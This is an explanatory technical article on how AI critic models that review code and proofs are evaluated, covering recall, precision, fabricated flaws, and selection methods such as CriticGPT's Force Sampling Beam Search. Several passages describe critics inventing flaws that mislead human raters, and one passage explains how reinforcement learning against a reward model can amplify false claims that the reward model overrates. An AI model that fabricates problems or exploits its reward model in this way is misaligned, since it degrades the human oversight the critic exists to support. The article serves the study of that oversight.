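# Decoding and selection methods that trade critique recall against fabricated flaws

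## What a critic model writes and how its errors are counted

A critic is a language model that takes a task and an answer to it, and points out problems in the answer. The answer may be a program, a mathematical proof or an ordinary chatbot reply. Developers use critics to help people grade the output of other models, review code and check proofs. A critic can miss a real flaw or report one that does not exist. Training affects both errors, but developers can also change the balance between them after training, for instance by sampling many critiques and choosing among them, or by running a second check on each reported flaw. Some of these methods may catch more real flaws at the same rate of invented ones, while others may only reduce one error by increasing the other. Readers need to know how the errors were counted to tell which of these a method does.

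### A program that checks file paths

CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4, supplies a convenient example. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, print its output on a short programming task. The user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4's answer converts the path to its absolute form and tests whether the resulting text starts with `/safedir`. That test is unsafe: a path into a directory named `/safedir_private` starts with the same eight characters. CriticGPT quotes the offending line and comments that users could get round it with a similarly named directory or with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. It recommends the function `os.path.commonpath` instead. (That would stop the first trick but not the second, since the function does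 not follow links. Counts of a critic's errors usually ignore the quality of the remedy.)

The other comments are weaker. One complaint is that the program opens files only for reading, though the user never asked for writing. The same comment includes a warning against opening files without specifying a mode, but the program does specify one. Another complaint is that printing an error message could expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues judge that CriticGPT caught a real vulnerability and overstated the severity of the other issues.

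A *critique* is the critic's whole output for one answer. A *claim* is a single alleged problem within the critique, tied to a place in the answer. CriticGPT attaches comments to quoted passages, and each comment usually holds one claim, but some hold more. The comment about reading and writing, for example, holds two claims, one petty and one false.

### Why raters need help, and how a critic can hurt them

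OpenAI built CriticGPT for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. If the raters overlook a flaw, training can reward it. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes on each answer, yet they caught substantially fewer deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT, or even ChatGPT prompted for a critique.

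The same team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because they believed a false claim in the critique.

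The main harm of an invented flaw is that it can lead a person to misjudge the answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, reports that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing hallucinated problems. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured a similar effect in raters who checked sentences for factual accuracy. On sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence and was wrong, unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time, and raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict did significantly worse. Accuracy did not drop for raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence (64.0%). Where the fact-checker was right, the same evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.

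Wrong advice does not always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the suggestions were right and did not change significantly where they were wrong. But a critique looks more like the harmful condition in the Google DeepMind study than like a choice between two answers, because it asserts that something is wrong and gives a reason. A critic that finds flaws does not always improve ratings, either. When McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to pick the working solution from a pair of answers to a hard programming-contest problem, critiques did not help significantly.

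### Recall, precision and the status of nitpicks

A *fabricated flaw* is a claim that describes a problem the answer does not have. OpenAI's papers call it a "hallucinated bug" and its rating form calls it a "fake problem". A *nitpick* is a claim that is true but too minor to be worth raising, such as a complaint that the function name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. With these terms, the two basic measures are:

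recall = real flaws the critique points out ÷ all real flaws in the answer

precision = claims that identify real flaws ÷ all claims in the critique

Suppose a program has 4 real flaws and a critique makes 5 claims. Three correctly identify different flaws, one is fabricated, and one is a nitpick. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. The nitpick lowers precision even though it isn't false. If a study counted only fabricated flaws as errors, precision would be 4/5, or 0.80, so the treatment of nitpicks matters a good deal when comparing figures across papers.

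There is a reason to count nitpicks as errors. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that, unlike CriticGPT, can read a whole repository and run code. They want it to report findings that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

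When a critic model reports a typo in a comment in someone's private research notebook, the finding is almost certainly correct. But its net value is negative, because fixing the typo has almost no benefit and reading the finding takes time.

Counting also requires a rule for matching claims to flaws, or a critic could get credit three times for one bug by describing it in three ways. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training models that judge pairs of answers, uses a strict one-to-one rule in its evaluation. A language model turns human feedback into a checklist, extracts the claims from a critique, and matches them to checklist items. The score is F1 = 2M/(a + h), where M is the total weight of the matches, a the number of claims and h the number of checklist items. If every match has a weight of 1, the example gives 2 × 3/(5 + 4), about 0.67, which is the harmonic mean of its precision and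 recall.

Precision also needs a rule for critiques that make no claims. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) sets it to zero, which would penalize a critic for correctly finding no flaws in a flawless answer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding up correct and false detections over all proofs before calculating precision. It also reports the average number of false errors per proof, which is useful because a critic that doubles both its correct and its false claims keeps the same precision but gives its reader twice as many false ones.

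### What raters record in practice

Nobody has a complete list of the real flaws in an ordinary program, so studies of critics rely on substitutes. The CriticGPT team paid contractors to insert bugs. In one illustration, `[[]] * n` replaces a correct line that builds a list of n separate lists. The new line looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so changing one entry changes them all. The contractor describes the bug in writing. Raters then see four critiques side by side, without knowing who or what wrote them, and rate from 1 to 7 whether each one pointed out the described bug.

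This *inserted-bug measure* is recall for one known flaw. A critique can miss every other flaw and still score 7, and false claims don't lower its score. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on papers with injected errors, reports only recall because a comment on an unaltered passage may identify a real flaw or be a hallucination. In the CriticGPT data, inserted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot, and the critic learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

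In a second question on the form, raters score the critique's *comprehensiveness*, meaning whether it missed any clear and severe problems, from 1 (problems missing) to 7 (all problems mentioned). This comes closer to measuring full recall, but it depends on raters knowing about the flaws the critique left out. Critics are needed because raters often don't know about such flaws. A rater who overlooks the same flaw as the critic will rate the critique as comprehensive.

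Raters also judge whether the critique contains at least one fake problem and, separately, whether it contains at least one nitpick. On both questions, 1 means no, 4 means unsure and 7 means yes. The fake-problem score therefore records how confident the rater is that a fake problem exists, not how many there are, so a critique with one fabricated flaw can get the same score as a critique with six.

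The *fake-problem measure* also penalizes long critiques. If each claim independently has probability q of being fabricated, a critique with m claims contains at least one fabricated flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. With q at 10%, that probability is 19% for two claims, 41% for five and 65% for ten. A method that only shortens critiques will therefore score better on this measure without making any claim more reliable.

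McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed significantly more about the inserted bug than about comprehensiveness, nitpicks or hallucinated problems. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) also found high agreement about whether reviews identified a specific flaw. A person and a model each judged whether 100 reviews of flawed claims had identified the flaw, raised only other concerns or raised no concerns. They agreed on 95 reviews, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected statistic) of 0.90. Neither used the "no concerns" label, because every model found something to criticise when asked for a review.

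Fabricated flaws are harder to agree on because somebody has to establish that the alleged problem doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues print a critique of an encryption program and note that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. A reader needs to know Python's cryptography libraries to work it out. Measurements of fabricated flaws are therefore noisier than measurements of inserted bugs, and a small improvement in the fabrication results deserves more suspicion.

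### Why the two errors rise together

McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated problem. Models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. This is partly because each extra claim gives the model another chance to find a particular flaw or invent one.

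The extra claims are also usually less likely to be correct. For example, a critic might identify five different possible flaws in the program with four flaws, with chances of being real of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. If it reports only the first two, it will make 1.7 correct claims on average, for a recall of about 0.43 and a precision of 0.85. If it reports all five, it will average 3 correct claims, which gives the earlier figures of 0.75 and 0.60. The critic has the same information in both cases, and only its stopping point differs. OpenAI's team made that point adjustable with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that adds a variable bonus for length to a critique's quality score.

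### Reversed names in proof checking

Much of the recent evidence comes from models that check mathematical proofs, where the word "positive" can be misleading. In ordinary bug-hunting it means a detected flaw, but *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true positive rate as accuracy on *correct* samples and the true negative rate as accuracy on incorrect ones. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) and *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) use the same convention. Barkallah and colleagues instead treat "contains error" as the positive class.

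| What happened | Name if a correct proof is "positive" | Name if an error is "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Critic rejects a flawed proof | true negative | true positive |
| Critic accepts a flawed proof | false positive | false negative |
| Critic rejects a sound proof | false negative | false positive |
| Critic accepts a sound proof | true positive | true negative |

Under the more common convention, the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed proofs that the critic catches, which is its recall at the level of whole proofs. One minus the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound proofs that it wrongly rejects. "Balanced F1" in these papers is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which differs from the F1 that combines precision and recall.

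Precision depends on both rates and on the share of proofs that are flawed. On Kong and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. If 50 of 100 proofs are flawed, those rates imply about 37 correct rejections and 11 wrong ones, a precision of 78%. If only 10 are flawed, they imply about 7 correct rejections and 19 wrong ones, and precision drops to 28%.

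A critic's verdict on a whole proof can also be right for the wrong reason. If the critic rejects a flawed proof because of a fabricated flaw and misses the real one, the verdict still counts as a true negative. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) avoids this by giving credit only when the critic identifies the erroneous step. Kong and colleagues scored verdicts with and without requiring the critic's explanation to agree with the experts' analysis. The requirement lowered GPT-5.5's rate on invalid proofs from 73.3% to 55.1%.

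## How to tell a better frontier from a different point on the same one

Most selection methods have two steps, and separating them helps show whether a method does more than move a critic's stopping point. The first step collects a *candidate pool*, which is all the claims or critiques sampled before any selection. In the second, a selector scores and ranks the candidates and keeps those above a cut. Each cut gives one *operating point*, a pair of recall and precision, and the best precision at each level of recall forms the method's *frontier*.

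Moving the cut slides the operating point along this curve. A method moves the curve outward only if it gives higher precision at the same recall, or higher recall at the same precision.

### Ten claims and two scorers

Suppose a pool contains ten claims about one program. Four identify different real flaws (R) and six are false (F), and the program has no other flaws. Two scorers rank the same ten claims, most credible first:

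Scorer A: R F R F R F F R F F

Scorer B: R R F R F R F F F F

| Recall | Claims kept under A | Precision under A | Claims kept under B | Precision under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.67 |

The scorers tie on the first claim, but after that no cutoff under A reaches B's curve. Finding three of the four flaws means reading two false claims under A and one under B. Finding all four means reading four false claims under A and two under B. Changing the cutoff under A only moves you to a different row of A's column.

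Rescaling the scores does not improve the frontier either. Suppose scorer A gives its top claims 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and a developer squares every score. A threshold of 0.8 now keeps two claims instead of four. The critic looks stricter, but the claims stay in the same order, so the available operating points are the same. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the top candidate unchanged, apart from ties.

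The same logic limits calibration, which adjusts scores so that, for instance, claims scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. On image-recognition tasks, a common calibration method called temperature scaling made the confidence scores more accurate but left the classifiers about as far from a perfect ordering as before. Temperature scaling can reorder a few items when there are several classes, so it has a small effect. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the distance from a perfect ordering the most, because it changed which images ranked above which. Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold. It can also change the order if it uses information besides the score, such as the length of the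 critique, or if it adjusts scores differently for different programs and the developer then applies one threshold to all of them.

### The best possible order

How good can the order get? A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 gives the limit. For each claim, take whatever evidence the scorer has and compute

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim is real) ÷ P(evidence | claim is false)

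The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that keeping the claims with the highest likelihood ratios, with ties broken at random if necessary, retains the largest possible share of real claims for a given limit on the share of false claims kept. Multiplying a claim's likelihood ratio by the odds that a random claim from the pool is real gives the odds that that claim is real, so ranking claims by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by their probability of being real.

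The lemma concerns shares of real and false claims, but it carries over to precision. If π is the share of the pool that is real, T the share of real claims kept and F the share of false claims kept, then

precision = πT ÷ (πT + (1 − π)F)

At a fixed T, precision rises as F falls. A plot of T against F is an ROC curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that one method's curve dominates another's on the ROC plot if and only if it dominates on the precision–recall plot. So the likelihood-ratio order also gives the best precision at every level of recall, provided each real claim describes a different flaw. If two claims describe the same flaw, a selector can do better by dropping the repeat.

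"For given evidence" is an important condition. Suppose 40% of a large pool is real, and the only evidence is whether a second critique repeats the claim, which happens for 60% of real claims and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3 for repeated claims and 0.5 for the rest. Keeping only the repeated claims gives a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.67. To reach a recall of 0.80, the selector must add half of the unrepeated claims at random, since nothing distinguishes them, and precision drops to 0.47. (Drawing a straight line between the operating points on either side would suggest 0.53. Davis and Goadrich warn against this kind of interpolation on precision–recall plots.)

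Suppose the selector also tests each claim, and the test confirms 80% of real claims and 10% of false ones. Keeping only the confirmed claims gives the same recall of 0.80 at a precision of 0.84, which no ranking based on the old evidence could have achieved.

The code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe shows both kinds of change. Developer guidelines move it along one frontier, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Giving GPT-5 access to the whole repository and the ability to run code moved it to a better frontier, where it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

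A real scorer may fall well short of the lemma's limit. A reward model, which gives a critique a quality score learned from human ratings, has to estimate how likely a claimed flaw is to be real, and its estimates can rank claims poorly. A better scorer can then improve on it using the same evidence, as B does over A.

### Flaws that never enter the pool

Selection cannot recover a flaw that no candidate mentions. If the program in the example had a fifth flaw that was missing from the pool, even a perfect ranking of the ten claims could not raise recall above 0.80.

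Sampling more critiques can raise this ceiling. If each critique independently mentions a flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of N critiques mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses this formula for the chance that a set of sampled answers contains a correct one. If p is 10%, the chance is 57% for 8 critiques and 97% for 32. If p is zero, sampling more critiques doesn't help. The extra critiques also add false claims. The same paper shows that with few samples, an imperfect verifier does nearly as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer, but with many samples its performance reaches a ceiling.

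*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested AI auditors on 110 short Python functions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Readings by three model families left 57 functions unflagged, and forty readings by six families still left 32. Two model raters judged that in 25 of those 32 cases the specification didn't settle what the function should return, so the auditors may not have had enough information to find some of these "flaws".

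Filters on conventional bug-finding tools also cannot find bugs that the tools missed. This limit applies to the best language-model filter in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which sorted a static analyser's warnings into real and false with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.94.

A pool with more real claims can extend the curve to higher recall without changing the rest of it. It reduces fabricated flaws at a given recall only if the selector can rank the new real claims above enough of the false ones.

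### Equal recall and whole curves

Anyone who claims that a method improves the frontier should compare its precision with the baseline's at equal recall and equal compute, across the whole curve. They should also check whether flagged flaws that are missing from the reference labels are real.

Methods should first be compared at equal recall, because precision alone is easy to raise. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, points out that deleting findings raises precision whenever the deletion rule is somewhat correlated with findings being wrong, and that the precision figure doesn't show how many real findings were also deleted. Deleting claims at random lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged on average. Beating random deletion therefore shows that a filter has some information about which claims are wrong, but not that it improves on the selector already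 in place.

In Dong's results on scientific code, rewording the auditor's task so that it judged one step of a problem instead of the whole problem cut the share of correct programs it flagged from 68.7% to 36.0%, and the share of defective programs it flagged from 87.7% to 72.8%. Discarding flags at random until 36.0% of correct programs remained flagged would have left only about 46% of defective programs flagged, so the rewording did far better than random discarding. Without the old wording's curve, we can't tell whether it also did better than a stricter flagging threshold under the old wording.

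Another of Dong's comparisons shows that recall alone can mislead. Dong first counted a function as flagged if any reading found a problem serious enough to block it. On the short Python functions, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30.0% of defective functions and 16.0% of correct ones over eight readings. A stronger model from the vendor whose model wrote the code flagged only about 3.6% of defective functions and 3.3% of correct ones. The recall ranking reversed when Dong counted any finding, however minor. The stronger model then flagged 59.1% of defective functions and 34.0% of correct ones, while Terra flagged 34.5% and 19.3%.

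To roughly match Terra's false-flag rate, the stronger model could apply the looser rule to a random 41% of functions and the blocking rule to the rest. It would then flag 16.0% of correct functions and about 27% of defective ones. That recall is close to Terra's 30.0% (95% interval 20.0% to 40.7%), so most of the 26-point gap in recall seems to come from where each model's threshold for flagging lay.

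A comparison at a single cut can also hide a real difference. In the ten-claim example, if a developer cuts both lists after five claims, scorers A and B each have a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60. Only a sweep shows that B could have dropped its fifth claim without losing recall. *Reified Context Models* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2015) reports a much larger hidden difference in handwriting recognition. Two methods had similar accuracy when they had to answer every example, 87.1% and 88.5%. When they had to reach 99% precision, one could answer 16% of the examples and the other 82%. Over a wide range, the weaker method's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, so raising its threshold did not improve precision.

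When two curves cross, one method is better for readers who want few false claims and the other for readers who want few missed flaws. Summaries such as the area under the curve still rank one method higher, but *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision–recall curve can favor different methods. It also warns that precision–recall curves are imprecise estimates when samples are small. In the ten-claim example, the difference at a recall of 0.75 is a single false claim, which would mean very little in an actual experiment on one program.

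### How F1 rises on an unchanged curve

Many papers report F1 as a single measure of quality. In the ten-claim example, it equals twice the number of real flaws kept, divided by the number of claims kept plus four. If scorer A originally kept only its top claim, its F1 was 2/5, or 0.40. Moving the cut to five claims raises F1 to 6/9, or 0.67. The ranking has not changed, and F1 rose only because the original cut was poorly placed for that measure.

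A poorly chosen cut can also make the better scorer look worse. If a developer keeps all ten claims under scorer B, F1 is 0.57, which is lower than the 0.67 that A reaches at its best cut. Comparing the highest F1 on each curve (0.67 for A and 0.80 for B) avoids this, as long as the developer picks the cuts on separate data. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, points out more generally that the threshold is the only degree of freedom left in a trained classifier, and that classifiers with identical curves can still have different F scores.

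F1 also fixes a trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms that may not suit the reader. Scorer A has exactly the same F1, 0.67, at five claims and at eight. The three extra claims contain one real flaw and two false ones, so they are worth reading only if catching one real flaw matters more than avoiding two false alarms. That depends on the program and on who reads the critique.

Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, can also rise without a better frontier, and it ignores how common flawed proofs are. Suppose a proof checker gives each proof a suspicion score. At a lenient cut it rejects 40% of flawed proofs and accepts 98% of sound ones, for a balanced F1 of 0.57. At a stricter cut on the same scores it rejects 75% and accepts 85%, and balanced F1 rises to 0.80. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, the lenient cut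 gives 40 correct rejections and 18 wrong ones, while the strict cut gives 75 and 135, so precision falls from 69% to 36%.

Papers that average F1 in different ways report different quantities. A critique with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.33, and so does one with the figures reversed. Averaging their F1 scores therefore gives 0.33, but averaging precision and recall first gives 0.6 for each, and so an F1 of 0.6.

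### Equal compute

More sampling can improve almost any method, so a fair comparison gives the baseline the same budget. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to find bugs in 20 software repositories and scored them against bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, with precision roughly flat (6.5% and 7.1%). This moved the operating point outward but raised the cost of a run from $8 to $131. A new selection method that achieved the same gain at $131 would have been no better than longer reasoning. By contrast, Luna at its highest setting beat GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort on both recall and precision, at about a fifth of the cost.

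Equal numbers of calls only approximate equal compute. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Both pairs had two reviews, so the difference can't be explained by reviewing twice instead of once. The second model may still just have been better at finding errors, since the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model. In proof checking, the pseudo-formal method of Barkallah and colleagues translates a proof and checks each part in a separate call. One run therefore takes more calls than one run of a direct judge, so the number of runs doesn't measure compute on the same scale for both.

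Comparing methods at one sampling budget may not be enough. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways of using a verifier to choose among sampled answers, and proves that, for a given question, the final accuracy depends on the verifier only through its ROC curve. With few samples, accuracy depends on the part of the curve where the verifier accepts almost everything, and with many samples, on the part where it accepts almost nothing. Two verifiers can therefore perform equally well at a small budget and very differently at a large one.

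### Real flaws that the labels leave out

All of these comparisons assume that someone knows which claimed flaws are real. Researchers usually match claims to a list of known flaws and count unmatched claims as false. If the list is incomplete, real but unlisted flaws count as fabricated, so measured precision is a lower bound on true precision.

Precision measured against a list of known flaws can be far lower than true precision. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that existed in the repositories at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed in the following 18 months. No agent's precision against this list exceeded 8.1%. But when a panel of AI judges tried to demonstrate the reported bugs that weren't on the list with working examples, it confirmed 84% of them. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that neither had judged inconclusive. So of 100 typical findings,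 about 85 were real, but only about 7 were on the list.

The team estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs present at the start, depending on the statistical model and whether the horizon was five or ten years. Even an ideal tool that found exactly those bugs would have had a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

The lower bound assumes that the recorded flaws are real, but the team manually checked 100 bugs from the list and rejected 12. Even a real bug is not always worth reporting. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade, so some of these findings may be closer to nitpicks than to flaws a reader wants to hear about.

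Incomplete labels can also reverse a comparison. For example, two methods might each report ten claims. Method A reports six recorded flaws and four fabricated ones. Method B reports five recorded flaws, three real but unrecorded ones, and two fabricated ones. A has higher measured precision (0.60 against 0.50), but B has higher true precision (0.80 against 0.60). Incomplete labels most understate the precision of methods that find unusual flaws. Measured precision was still somewhat informative in the PROBE data, where three of the four models that scored lowest on it also had significantly fewer findings confirmed by the panel.

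Researchers disagree about how much to worry about unrecorded errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) treats its 91 annotated errors in 83 scientific papers as exhaustive because its case studies suggested that unrecorded errors were highly unlikely. But Dong read every flag on supposedly clean reports and datasets and found that some described real defects introduced while constructing the test items. Planting errors doesn't solve the problem either. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) uses 100 planted errors, but it does not estimate precision and recommends that experts verify each flagged issue.

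Some studies have done that checking. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), experts read 150 comments by 11 code-review tools and judged that 91 (60.7%) identified real issues. The benchmark's automated measure, based on whether developers acted on a comment, ranked the tools similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.69. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked all 316 problems that an AI checker flagged in 60 published papers. The study estimated recall separately, using 90 errors inserted into 15 papers. The human check gives a sound estimate of precision, but precision and recall were measured on different papers and different kinds of error, so they do not form a single operating point.

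## Force Sampling Beam Search

Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) makes CriticGPT keep adding comments past the point where it would normally end its critique with an end-of-sequence token (the marker that closes a language model's output). The procedure scores the resulting critiques with a reward model and chooses one by a rule that a developer can adjust to favor shorter or longer critiques. Maja Trębacz devised it for the CriticGPT paper.

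### Building the candidates

The forcing relies on CriticGPT's output format. Each comment follows a *highlight*, which opens with three backticks and quotes a passage from the answer. If the search program adds three backticks to the end of a critique, the critic has to quote a passage, and it then comments on it.

McAleese and colleagues ran the search with these settings:

1. Start with an empty critique, append the opening mark and sample n = 4 continuations. Each one runs until the critic ends it, so each is a complete critique with at least one highlight.
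2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the k = 2 highest.
3. Strip the end-of-sequence token from both, and delete the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Append the opening mark again and sample four continuations of each critique.
4. Score the eight new critiques, keep the best two, and repeat until there have been d = 4 rounds.
5. Choose the final critique from everything generated in all four rounds.

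The deletion in step 3 removes closing remarks. For example, one printed critique of an encryption program ends with a reminder that the issues above need attention, which would make no sense before another comment.

The opening round extends one empty critique and gives n candidates. Each of the other d − 1 rounds extends k critiques and gives nk candidates. The total is therefore

n + nk(d − 1) = n[k(d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

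These 28 candidates are less varied than 28 independent critiques. The last eight extend at most two critiques from the round before, and those two may share their opening comment. If a critique in the opening round mentions a real flaw but ranks below the top two, no later round builds on it. The final choice covers all rounds, so the search can still return that critique, but it can't add the comment about the flaw to another critique. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N for independent critiques therefore doesn't apply to this pool.

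Forcing also sets a minimum length, because a critique from round r has at least r highlights. All 28 candidates therefore have at least one highlight, and at least 24 have two or more. On a flawless answer, FSBS would still return a comment, which would be false or petty unless the critic happened to write that the quoted passage was fine. The published results don't cover this case, because every answer in the main FSBS comparison had a bug that a person had already found, and the experiment on "flawless" ChatGPT answers used CriticGPT without the search.

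Forcing alone only makes the critic stop later, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Any further benefit has to come from sampling several continuations and choosing well among them. Suppose the next forced comment has a 40% chance of describing a real flaw. The chance that at least one of four independent continuations describes a real flaw is then 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%. A perfect reward model would therefore add a real flaw 87% of the time, compared with 40% for one that chose at random. Where a given search falls between those figures depends on its reward model. Samples from one critic tend to repeat each other, so even a perfect reward model would add a real flaw less than 87% of the time.

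### What the reward model learned

OpenAI trained the reward model on contractors' comparisons of critiques. The contractors who inserted bugs had access to a critic, and the team asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this requirement, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

After inserting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The reward model learned to predict the contractors' rankings of overall quality. It started from the same checkpoint as CriticGPT, and its training data included all the critique comparisons and as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the compute budget allowed. The totals and average lengths that McAleese and colleagues give for the critique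 data imply about 7,300 altered programs, 5,700 unaltered ones and 45,000 model-written critiques.

The overall rating already reflects a trade-off, because contractors were told to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. A high reward score therefore means that a critique strikes roughly the balance these contractors liked, including their preference for brevity. The reward model also gives the whole critique a single score. If a critique makes three good comments and a fabricated one, the score doesn't show which to remove, and the critique may still outscore a shorter one with no false claims.

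Training on programs with known bugs seems to have improved the reward model. Contractors agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unaltered programs, where they had no reference bug to look for. Critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse in automated evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier comparisons produced a worse reward model. The experiment doesn't isolate how much a worse reward model would hurt the search, because the team also used the reward model to train the critic.

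CriticGPT had already been trained with reinforcement learning to produce critiques with high reward scores, and FSBS then selects for the same scores. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of false claim, training will make the critic more likely to produce it, and the search may then select it.

### The length modifier

The search makes its final choice by maximising

reward score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights

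McAleese and colleagues at one point call the modifier a "length penalty", but the formula has a plus sign, so a positive value rewards length and only a negative value penalizes it.

The earlier rounds keep critiques by reward score alone, without using the modifier. The pool of 28 candidates is therefore the same for every modifier value, so a developer can generate it once and then see which critique each value would select.

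For example, suppose the pool contains four critiques that are worth considering:

| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total at modifier 0 | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.9** | 3.1 |
| C | 6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | **3.4** |
| D | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The modifier is the amount of reward score the rule will give up for one more highlight. With no modifier, the rule picks A. B has two more highlights than A and a reward score 0.3 lower, so A and B tie at a modifier of 0.15. C has two more highlights than B and a reward score 0.9 lower, so B and C tie at 0.45.

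No value of the modifier selects D, because D beats B only if the modifier is above 0.5 and beats C only if it is below 0.4. On a plot of reward score against highlights, the straight line from B to C is at 0.25 at five highlights, and D lies just below it at 0.2. A rule that adds a fixed amount per highlight can never select a critique that lies below a line joining two others. A developer who wanted five highlights could get D by choosing the highest-scoring critique with that many.

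This could matter for accuracy, because neither the reward score nor the number of highlights is a count of real flaws. Suppose the program has four real flaws and each highlight carries one claim. A makes two claims, both real. Three of B's four claims are real, as are four of C's six and four of D's five. C and D then both have a recall of 1.0, but D is better because its precision is 0.80 and C's is 0.67. Even so, no modifier selects D. Changing the modifier can't move the frontier, but a more accurate reward model could. If it gave D a score of 0.3, the rule would choose D for any modifier between 0.4 and 0.5.

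Counting highlights is also a crude way to measure length. CriticGPT's comment on read and write modes in the file-path program made two claims but would count as one highlight. A critique that split one complaint across two highlights would get the bonus twice, unless the reward model scored it lower for repetition.

The team tried four values of the modifier. It identified them by where the chosen critiques fell among the lengths sampled during the search, and gave no numerical values:

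| Percentile of sampled length | Average highlights, CriticGPT | Average highlights, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2 | 4 |
| 25th | 3 | 5 |
| 50th | 4 | 6 |
| 75th | 5 | 7 |

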